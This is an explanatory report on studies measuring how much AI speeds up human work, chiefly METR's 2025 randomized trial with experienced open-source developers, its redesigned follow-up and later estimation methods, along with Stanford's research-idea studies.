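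For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced on their own. Those grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People who used the models averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved on the weak models' work but made the strong models' work worse, even though submitting the best models' answers unchanged would usually have earned them the bonus. Merali attributes this to people pulling good answers back towards their own standard. They may also have asked the models worse questions than Merali did, which would make it a problem of elicitation. In either case, testing the models alone would have shown rapid progress that did not carry over to the work people submitted.

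### Research ideas at Stanford

Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant, $880,000 over two years, to Stanford University for an experiment on how well AI agents generate ideas for machine learning research. The grant page does not specify which call funded it. The benchmark call fits better because it offered between $300,000 and $3 million for tests of AI agents, while a grant of this size would have used almost half of the other call's budget.

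The project leader, Tatsunori Hashimoto, co-wrote the study that followed, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Si, Yang and Hashimoto thank Open Philanthropy for its support, along with a private research institute, two US government agencies, Meta, IBM and Amazon, so Open Philanthropy paid for only part of the work. None of the three companies made the model that the study tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

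Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers to write one idea each, within ten days, on topics such as reducing false statements by language models. Their AI agent read related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, discarded the duplicates and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI's prose. Then 79 researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

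The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, averaging 5.64 against 4.84, and the difference held up in three statistical tests. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for the AI and 4.68 for the humans. But most of the human writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas, so the AI's ideas were compared with fairly ordinary work. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both rated the same ideas as good or bad, the two groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

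Like the experts who marked RAND's and OpenAI's biological plans, these reviewers scored proposals that nobody had carried out. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random, and reviewers scored the finished projects. The scores changed as follows, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later analysis of the two studies.

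| Change in average score after execution | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 and the human ideas from 4.83 to 4.78. This put the AI ideas behind, although the final difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and they were too generous to the AI ideas. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists no papers, so it is unclear whether the $880,000 also paid for this second study.

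Neither Stanford study measures uplift, because both compare researchers' ideas with those of an AI working alone. A person using the AI could do better than the AI, by picking out its best ideas and fixing their flaws, or worse than the unaided researchers, if the AI distracts them from a better idea of their own. Judging how well people would do with an AI from how well it does alone can therefore lead to large errors. In Merali's study, the best models did much better alone than when the professionals used them.

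Si and colleagues came closest to measuring uplift in a third condition, where the first author chose the best of the AI's ideas by hand. Those ideas scored 5.34 overall, higher than the AI's own selection and the human ideas. But one person made all the choices, and nobody measured how good that person's ideas would have been without the AI.

Stanford's comparison is still useful for a different question. Open Philanthropy's benchmark call was about whether AI agents could take over steps in research that people now do, especially in research on AI itself. The relevant test for that question compares the AI with the person it might replace. An uplift trial is more useful while people still do the work and AI assists them.

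## METR's 2025 trial with experienced software developers

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran an uplift trial in which it paid 16 experienced software developers to do tasks they had already planned, in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them a fifth.

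### Why METR ran it and who paid

METR studies whether AI companies might lose control of the systems they build. One of its worries is that AI could speed up AI research, since better models would then help produce still better ones. When recruiting developers, METR told them it wanted to know when models might start such a feedback loop. It also explained that it didn't want to rely on benchmarks because they are tidier than real programming and soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish good models from one another.

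The trial tests this only indirectly. METR preferred projects relevant to AI but didn't require them. Of the 246 tasks, 40 came from recognisable machine-learning libraries, such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers. Another 55 came from projects METR kept anonymous, and most of the rest came from projects that had little to do with AI, such as a compiler for the programming language Haskell. AI researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the results, and METR didn't time either activity.

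Donors paid for the trial. METR's *Why donate?* lists it among the work that their support made possible, but doesn't link it to a particular gift. The largest gift METR has announced from before the trial came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists convened by the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR would receive about $17 million to test whether AI systems can act autonomously in dangerous ways. METR's other named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Open Philanthropy isn't on METR's list, but its grantee Merali commented on drafts of the paper, as did Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls and is now on METR's staff.

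METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, although several give it free use of their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has listed this access among the incentives that could compromise its independence. The trial was independently funded by the usual standard of who provides the money and who controls the work.

The result was also awkward for METR. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said that many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared. It had also recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one to two hours. Researchers with those views had little reason to hope that AI would slow developers down, so their hopes are less likely to have influenced the finding.

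### A coin flip for each task

METR recruited developers through its own contacts, online forums and the contributor lists of popular projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and about 20 of them had enough experience and time to take part. METR later excluded three people, two because their projects had paused and one for using AI on many tasks where it was forbidden. The remaining 16 had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and were open source, meaning that anyone can read the code and propose changes.

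Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR randomized the tasks only after it had the forecasts. Of the completed tasks, 136 were in the AI arm and 110 in the control arm.

In the AI arm, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. It also gave them basic training during a half-hour call. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In the control arm, they could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI.

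The developers did the tasks in any order and usually recorded their screens. When they finished one, they normally sent the code to another developer on the project for review, then made any changes the reviewer asked for. They reported how long they had actively worked on the task before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 for about 490 hours of work. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which would have rewarded developers for splitting tasks up or lowering their standards.

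The developers in METR's trial described each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so the trial could measure how long they took to finish a job that was already defined. Some earlier studies of developers at work had measured productivity by counting lines of code or proposed changes. AI can raise both counts even when no more work gets done, because it may write longer code for the same job, or developers may submit one piece of work in several parts.

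METR randomized tasks rather than developers because developers differ so much. Suppose that eight of the 16 developers usually need 60 minutes for an ordinary task, the other eight need 120, and AI makes no difference. If METR had randomized developers, one arm could have ended up with six fast developers and two slow ones. That arm would average 75 minutes per task and the other 105, a 40% difference that has nothing to do with AI. A split at least that uneven would happen about 13% of the time. Because METR randomized tasks, each developer worked in both arms, so a fast developer lowered the average time in both.

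This design risks habits carrying over from the AI tasks. It may also put off the developers who rely on AI most, because they would have to do about half of their tasks without it.

### From minutes to a percentage

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 for tasks in the AI arm and 0 for tasks in the control arm. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. α sets the baseline, δ describes how actual times rise with forecasts, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, β represents the same percentage change for a twenty-minute task as for a two-hour one. That change is e^β − 1, and a positive value means that tasks took longer with AI.

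Four invented tasks show why the forecast is in the equation.

| Task | Arm | Forecast without AI, minutes | Actual time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | Control | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | AI | 80 | 96 |
| 4 | AI | 120 | 144 |

The two AI tasks each took 1.2 times as long as forecast, while the two control tasks took exactly as long as forecast. The regression gives β = ln 1.2 = 0.182, and e^0.182 − 1 = 0.20, so AI increases the time taken by 20%. Comparing the average times, 120 minutes for the AI tasks and 80 for the control tasks, would overstate the increase as 50% because the AI tasks were bigger to begin with.

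In the real trial, developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI happened to be higher in the AI arm, averaging 116 minutes compared with 106 minutes in the control arm. A simple comparison of actual times would give a slowdown of 34%, and the regression, which adjusts for these forecasts, reduces it to 19%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, according to METR (2026). Taking logs of its endpoints gives a β of about 0.175 with a standard error of 0.079. The slowdown is only just statistically significant. The trial was much better able to detect the 24% saving that the developers expected. With this standard error, it had about a 93% chance of detecting a true saving of that size.

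The paper cites no pre-registration. The closest substitute is a description that METR sent to outside forecasters during the trial, which defined the result as a simple ratio of average times. The slowdown would have been 34% by that measure, so METR's choice of regression made the headline figure smaller.

### Slower work that felt faster

The developers gave their own view of AI's effect twice, and both times they thought it saved time.

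| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

Outside experts predicted even larger savings. But the developers had spent weeks using the tools on their own code, and their estimates barely moved.

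The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they were fairly good at forecasting how long tasks would take and had some idea of where AI would be useful. Tasks that they expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 in the AI arm and 0.59 in the control arm. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted that it would save the most time (a third or more), and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them.

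Part of the reason may be that developers do each task only once. A developer who spends 90 minutes fixing a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken 75 without it. After the trial, each developer also gave a single estimate covering all their tasks, and some had their exit interviews up to six weeks after finishing their last task.

Some developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because they found the work more pleasant or still thought AI made them faster.

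METR considered making the gap between the measured effect and the developers' beliefs its headline result, because the evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The interval for the measured effect comes close to zero, but even its lower limit, a 2% slowdown, is 22 points away from what the developers believed afterwards. METR also expected the gap to hold in more settings than the exact size of the slowdown would. It led with the slowdown because it was confident in the measurement and wary of letting its own views about AI, which might be wrong, lead it to play down a result.

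For other research, the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is probably more useful than the slowdown itself. Companies and pollsters often ask workers how much time AI saves them. These 16 developers knew their work unusually well and had just spent weeks timing it, yet they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Survey estimates from people who have never timed their work deserve even less trust, although a group of 16 can't show how large the error usually is.

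### Looking for the cause

METR hired people to label 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for answers (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output (about 9%). They were also idle for somewhat more of the time.

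Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Most of these analyses divide a small sample into smaller groups, so the researchers treat them as suggestive.

The most direct of the five supported explanations is that the AI's code often wasn't good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and the time they spent asking for and checking the rest was wasted. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code by hand.

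AI also helped less because the developers already knew the code well. It slowed them more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced than on tasks that were newer to them. One developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues collected the experience ratings only for the second half of the tasks, so the comparison rests on limited data.

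Two more explanations concern the projects. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated codebases, where it sometimes made stray edits to unrelated parts of a file. They also relied on tacit knowledge of their projects, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay so that older software keeps working, and one compared the AI to a new contributor. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is mostly developers' own accounts, plus earlier trials that found time savings on small, new programs.

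The fifth explanation is over-optimism. Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping. This explains why the slowdown lasted through the trial, but something else must have made the AI slow to work with. According to The Decoder (2025), Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial, has since advised developers to set firm limits on how long they spend with language models.

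Another participant, who maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser, used AI to write large numbers of tests for it. The AI agent ignored conventions that were obvious from the neighbouring files and added too many comments. After several rounds of better instructions, it produced three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong in some bizarre way, and the developer had to start a new session. On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the official web standard, even after a long argument. The developer found that getting the agent to do everything was a kind of game, and more fun than typing out similar tests by hand, but didn't think it was faster.

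One of this developer's AI tasks took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes. The AI may not have been the cause, because forecasts for single tasks were often far off in both arms. For example, the same developer fixed a bug without AI in six minutes instead of the expected 20. Estimating AI's effect therefore requires averaging over many tasks.

Becker and colleagues re-estimated the slowdown in several ways to test some explanations that would have undermined the result, and they found evidence against those explanations.

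| Check | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by a different method | 20% |
| Using the length of screen recordings instead of reported times | 25% |
| Only developers who used similar code editors in both arms | 24% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Adding an hour of work after review to unreviewed tasks in one arm only | 14% or 23%, depending on the arm |

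The estimate from screen recordings covers only some of the tasks. Reported times for those tasks give almost the same estimate, 24%, so developers don't seem to have misreported their hours in a way that favoured either arm.

The developers didn't break the rules often enough to explain the result either. They used AI on three of the 54 control tasks in the labelled recordings, and they used no AI on about 16% of the AI tasks. Both would normally shrink any difference between the two groups of tasks.

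These checks all reuse the same developers and mostly the same tasks. They make it unlikely that one questionable choice in the analysis produced the slowdown, but they can't rule out bad luck in the random assignment, which only the confidence interval accounts for.

### Objections and replies

METR's trial included only 16 developers, but it randomized 246 tasks, which is enough to say something about those particular developers. Twelve of the 16 were slower with AI. If each developer had been equally likely to be faster or slower, at least 12 would have been slower only about 4% of the time. The result is harder to extend to developers who weren't in the trial. When Becker and colleagues also accounted for chance in who took part, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval started at a 2% slowdown, so it wouldn't need to widen much to include zero.

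Critics also pointed to the developers' lack of practice. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those with Cursor experience did no better than the rest, which suggests that learning the tool didn't explain the slowdown. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made no meaningful difference either.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* drew attention to the only developer who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and who was much faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down. Including them reduces the estimated time saving for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. The trial gives good evidence that a few dozen hours of practice weren't enough to make developers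 faster, but two people are too few to show what several hundred hours would do.

The jsdom maintainer had hardly used AI agents before, but didn't think inexperience explained much, because Cursor's agent wasn't hard to learn. But the maintainer hadn't written standing instructions to teach the agent the project's conventions, since that seemed like too much trouble for a few weekends of work. Someone who used AI on the same project every day might have written them and got more out of the agent. Becker and colleagues also leave open whether better elicitation would have helped, for example by having a model attempt each task many times and keeping the best attempt.

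The developers knew their code unusually well, which Becker and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Few programmers spend all their time on a large, old project that they have known for five years. METR chose such people partly because earlier research had concentrated on less experienced workers, who tended to gain the most from AI. The slowdown doesn't contradict the large time savings in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, where the task was to write a simple web server. Training data includes many simple web servers, but not the private reasons behind a mature project's design. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large time savings on new or unfamiliar code.

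Developers also chose their own tasks. They did so before random assignment, so their choices can't have made the two arms systematically different, but they do limit what the result covers. The tasks were smaller than the developers' usual work and probably better defined, which might have made them easier for AI but also easier for an expert working alone. The trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

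The developers' choices after the coin flip are a more serious concern. They could choose the order of their tasks, and might have saved the AI ones for when they were tired, though none reported doing so. They also failed to finish seven control tasks and six AI tasks, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task turned out to be too hard. If they gave up on hard tasks more quickly when they couldn't use AI, the control arm would have ended up with easier tasks. METR reviewed the dropped tasks, asked the developers about them, and found no sign of this.

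Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether heavy AI users had avoided the trial. None of the developers they spoke to during recruitment gave their AI use as a reason for declining, but one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't take part again, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. This reluctance became a much bigger problem in METR's next study.

Recording the developers and paying them by the hour may also have affected the result. The jsdom maintainer found that being recorded prevented distraction, and just sat down and coded during the tasks without AI. Working with AI involves pauses, which one developer spent on Twitter. Developers may be less focused when they work without AI outside the trial, in which case AI would slow their everyday work less. Because METR paid by the hour, developers also lost no money by experimenting with a slow tool.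 Several said that being in the experiment sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive, but those who said they used it as normal were slowed down by a similar amount.

### A snapshot of early 2025

The trial used good tools for its time, which Goedecke praised in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* because many studies of AI rely on models that are already out of date. But the developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, when coding agents were new. Cursor had made its agent the default only that February, and the developers mostly worked alongside a single agent, giving it instructions and checking each result. The jsdom maintainer later thought it would be better to write detailed instructions for all the tasks, give each one to a separate agent and review the finished work, so that a stuck agent wouldn't hold up the developer.

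The models of early 2025 could do more than the slowdown suggests. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, Becker and colleagues found that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix with no human help, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Many of these fixes would pass a benchmark that only runs the code, but the developers in the trial had to meet their projects' standards. This may explain much of the conflict between the slowdown and METR's earlier finding that AI could complete tasks of an hour or more. It also suggests that fairly modest improvements in the models could have turned the slowdown into a speedup. Becker and colleagues thought this might happen soon, and by early 2026 METR believed AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before.

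## How METR's developer studies were redesigned, August 2025 to November 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether AI still slowed experienced software developers down, as it had earlier that year. This trial had more participants and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping, because the design required every developer to do about half of their tasks without AI and a growing share of them no longer wanted to.

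### A larger trial with the same coin flip

Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, compared with 246 tasks in the first trial. The group still had a median of ten years' experience, but the newcomers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. AI might do better on those projects, because developers in the first trial had reported that it struggled with large, complicated codebases.

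The procedure was almost the same, with a coin flip for each task, but METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

The developers' habits had changed more than the trial had. During 2025 many open-source developers began using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can do a programming job with little supervision. A developer who is used to handing over whole jobs gives up much more when a task is randomly assigned to be done without AI than one who used AI mainly for suggestions.

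### The tasks that never reached the coin flip

Some developers declined to take part, and others joined but withheld some tasks. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, though the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

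An invented developer with six tasks shows what this does to the estimate. Each task would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Task | Minutes with AI | Submitted to the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 | Yes |
| 4 | 80 | Yes |
| 5 | 40 | No |
| 6 | 20 | No |

Across all six tasks, AI cuts the average time from 100 minutes to 73, a saving of 27%. The developer submits only the first four, where the average with AI is 95 minutes, so the researchers can expect to find a saving of 5%. The coin flips are fair, and 5% is the correct answer for those four tasks. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 27%.

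Developers who refuse to take part have the same effect. Suppose a second developer also has six 100-minute tasks, would need 50 minutes for each with AI, and stays out of the trial for that reason. The average saving across both developers is 38%, but the trial's estimate is still 5%.

Random assignment can't fix either problem, because both arise before tasks are assigned. A third problem arose after assignment, when some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, developers had left about as many tasks unfinished without AI (seven) as with it (six). If developers in the second trial abandoned the longest tasks when they couldn't use AI, the tasks they finished without AI would have been unusually quick, and AI would have looked less useful than it was.

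For these reasons METR thought that its estimates probably understated the benefit. It also thought that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. But the error also depends on how much time AI would have saved on the missing work. If one task in five were missing and AI would have cut the time those tasks took by 90%, a measured saving of 5% on the rest would mean a true saving of 22% across tasks of equal length.

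### A third of the pay

The pay cut probably made the reluctance worse. If a job takes one hour with AI and six without it, a developer works five extra hours if the coin flip rules out AI. METR paid $750 for those hours in the first trial and $250 in the second. A developer who would want $400 for five hours of avoidable work would have submitted the job in the first trial and withheld it in the second.

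METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut contributed. That is plausible, but the trial can't separate the two, because the pay fell while the tools were improving. If low pay was the main cause, a funder could fix the problem in the next trial by restoring the old rate, but if it was developers' expectations, the rate needed to get an unbiased sample will keep rising as AI improves.

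Tasks in the first trial took about two hours on average, so paying developers for 800 similar tasks would cost roughly $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at the old rate of $150.

### Time per task with several agents running

The first trial mainly measured how long a developer spent on each task, which made sense when people usually worked on one task at a time. But a developer with an agent might spend ten minutes writing instructions, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention but an hour by the clock. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI reduced the time by 60% or increased it by 20%, depending on which figure the developer reports.

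Counting only active time seems better, since the developer did useful work during the other 40 minutes. But developers who switch among several agents may not know how much time they spent on each job, and some told METR they had trouble reporting their times. METR considered this problem less serious than the missing tasks.

Agents also changed which tasks developers chose and what they produced, and even accurate time measurements can't account for these changes. Some developers reported that the code for a given task differed in quality between the two arms, or that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests. Others had begun choosing tasks that suited AI.

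METR (2026) later distinguished three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much AI speeds up the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much it speeds up the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth with AI, including the effect of switching to different kinds of work.

Suppose a developer used to take four hours to fix a bug, and fixed two in an eight-hour day. With AI, a fix takes three hours, so uplift on old tasks is 4/3, or about 1.3. The developer now fixes one bug a day and spends the other five hours making ten small charts, which take half an hour each with AI and would have taken four hours each by hand. Without AI, this new mix of work would have taken 44 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 44/8, or 5.5. If a chart is worth a fifth as much as a bug fix, the value of a day's work has risen from two bug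 fixes to the equivalent of three, so uplift in value is 1.5. All three figures are correct, but it would be misleading for the developer to say that AI makes them five times as productive.

### The estimates METR published

METR released its results despite these problems, with separate estimates for returning and new developers. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
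|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial are null. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from 17% less time to 5% more. That interval accounts only for chance and not for missing tasks, so the true saving could lie outside it.

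There is better evidence that something changed between the trials. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a swing as large as the one from +19% to −18% would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But the second figure leaves out six of the original developers, and the ten who returned may not be typical of the group. Those ten also had more practice with AI by then, so the swing can't be attributed to better models alone.

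METR believed that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, mainly because of conversations with participants. It called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) put the point more strongly, saying that the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models, though it also described the trial method as unreliable. The size of the change remains unknown, but the direction is likely to be right because the known biases mostly hide savings and the estimates already lean towards a saving.

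Many people missed that distinction. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the update, responded to posts that presented the 18% saving as the finding of a successful follow-up study. The posts used the larger estimate, which came from ten people, and left out its confidence interval. The more cautious reading, that a 4% saving among new developers means AI still helps very little, is similarly flawed because it assumes the submitted tasks were typical of all the developers' work.

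An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate what the missing work might add. It gave missing tasks the same weight as observed ones, used the largest effects in the data to stand in for missing developers, and arrived at a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure and did not present the result as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher if AI would have cut some of the missing jobs from 20 hours to two, as one participant described, because those jobs may have gained more than any in the data.

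### Estimates without a control arm

METR considered several ways to repair the trial. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would lower statistical power and require half of them to give up AI entirely, which would likely drive away even more of its keenest users.

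During 2026 METR tried several methods that didn't ask anyone to work without AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to do so. The cheapest used existing records. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times for the seven staff members.

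The title in METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, describes this method as a way to put an upper bound on productivity gains. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, so the method measures something close to uplift on new tasks. It would show a large uplift for the developer with the ten charts. The time the work would take without AI is also a model's guess, whereas in a trial somebody does the work without AI.

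Surveys are just as easy to run, but the first trial had shown how inaccurate developers' impressions could be. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered how much developers' beliefs had differed from the measured results in the first trial. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is more informative than either number, since consistent exaggeration would partly cancel out in the comparison. But people may exaggerate more as AI becomes more talked about.

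In July, a METR researcher tried to infer uplift from the amount of code people produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate is well below eight because coding is only part of their job. Kwa also assumed that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, so the conclusion weakens if much of the eightfold rise comes from AI's tendency to write longer code. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

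A much larger project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at a whole company. A small team examined internal records and interviewed employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the work took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, and that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

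METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but it couldn't compare Anthropic with a similar company working without AI. Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment comes closer than any developer trial to METR's original concern, whether AI speeds up AI research. But it measures how fast a company's models improve, and doubling researchers' productivity might not double that pace if experiments still have to wait for computers.

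### Two models and one task

On 30 November 2026, METR returned to random assignment, this time letting every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot run by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. They randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new examples.) Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

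This design avoids most of the second trial's problems. Participants can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most, because there is only one task and they don't choose it. They have less reason to refuse to take part, since the worst they can be randomly assigned is an older model. The study also measures everyone's work by the script's running time, so participants can't make AI look better or worse by aiming for a different standard.

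The pilot's headline result is a speedup of 1.8 times. To get it, the researchers first found how good a result people with Opus 4.6 had reached after the full eight hours. They then found how long people with Fable 5 needed to reach the same result, which was about 4.4 hours. The speedup is the ratio of the two times:

8 hours ÷ 4.4 hours ≈ 1.8.

In an invented example of how much the ratio can change, the script initially takes 100 minutes to run.

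| Active human hours | Script's running time with Opus 4.6 | Script's running time with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 6 | 55 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 8 | 50 minutes | 44 minutes |

The Opus 4.6 group's final script runs in 50 minutes. Interpolating between the Fable 5 group's results at four and six hours, that group reaches the same run time after 4.4 hours, which gives the ratio of 1.8. Its final script is only 12% faster than the Opus 4.6 group's, but improvements get harder to find as the work goes on, so a modest lead at the end can correspond to hours of extra work.

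Flat curves also make the ratio sensitive to small differences. If the Opus 4.6 group had finished at 47 minutes instead of 50, the Fable 5 group would have matched it at 5.6 hours, and the speedup would have been 1.4. A few unusually good or bad participants could shift a group's average by three minutes unless the groups were large.

Because nobody in this comparison works without AI, the ratio measures progress between two models and leaves the total benefit of AI unknown. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, the total is 1.8, and if it slows people to 0.8 of their normal speed, the total is about 1.4. Multiplying the ratios assumes that each comparison uses the same task and target. Someone working without AI might never reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight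 hours, in which case the total speedup on this task would have no finite value.

Merali's trials had also randomized people among models, but they kept a group without AI, which let them estimate both the total benefit of AI and the gain from better models. This was possible because the work consisted of short, fixed tasks for people recruited online. METR could probably still include a group without AI in its pilot if it paid enough, since participants on a fixed task have no project of their own to neglect. However, working without AI for eight hours is much more to ask than translating without it for ten minutes. People who have stopped working without AI may also be out of practice, which would make AI look more useful than it was when they still worked that way.

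A forum post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposed a cheaper substitute for the missing arm. Engineers would use each new model on about 50 fixed tasks, averaging an hour each, at a cost of around $10,000 per model. Their times would be compared with estimates of how long an unaided person would need, such as 80 hours to write a basic JavaScript interpreter. This would give a figure for the total benefit, but any error in the estimates would carry over into the result. If the interpreter would actually take 40 hours, the reported uplift would be twice the true uplift. METR's pilot measures both sides of its comparison, so it doesn't rely on such estimates.

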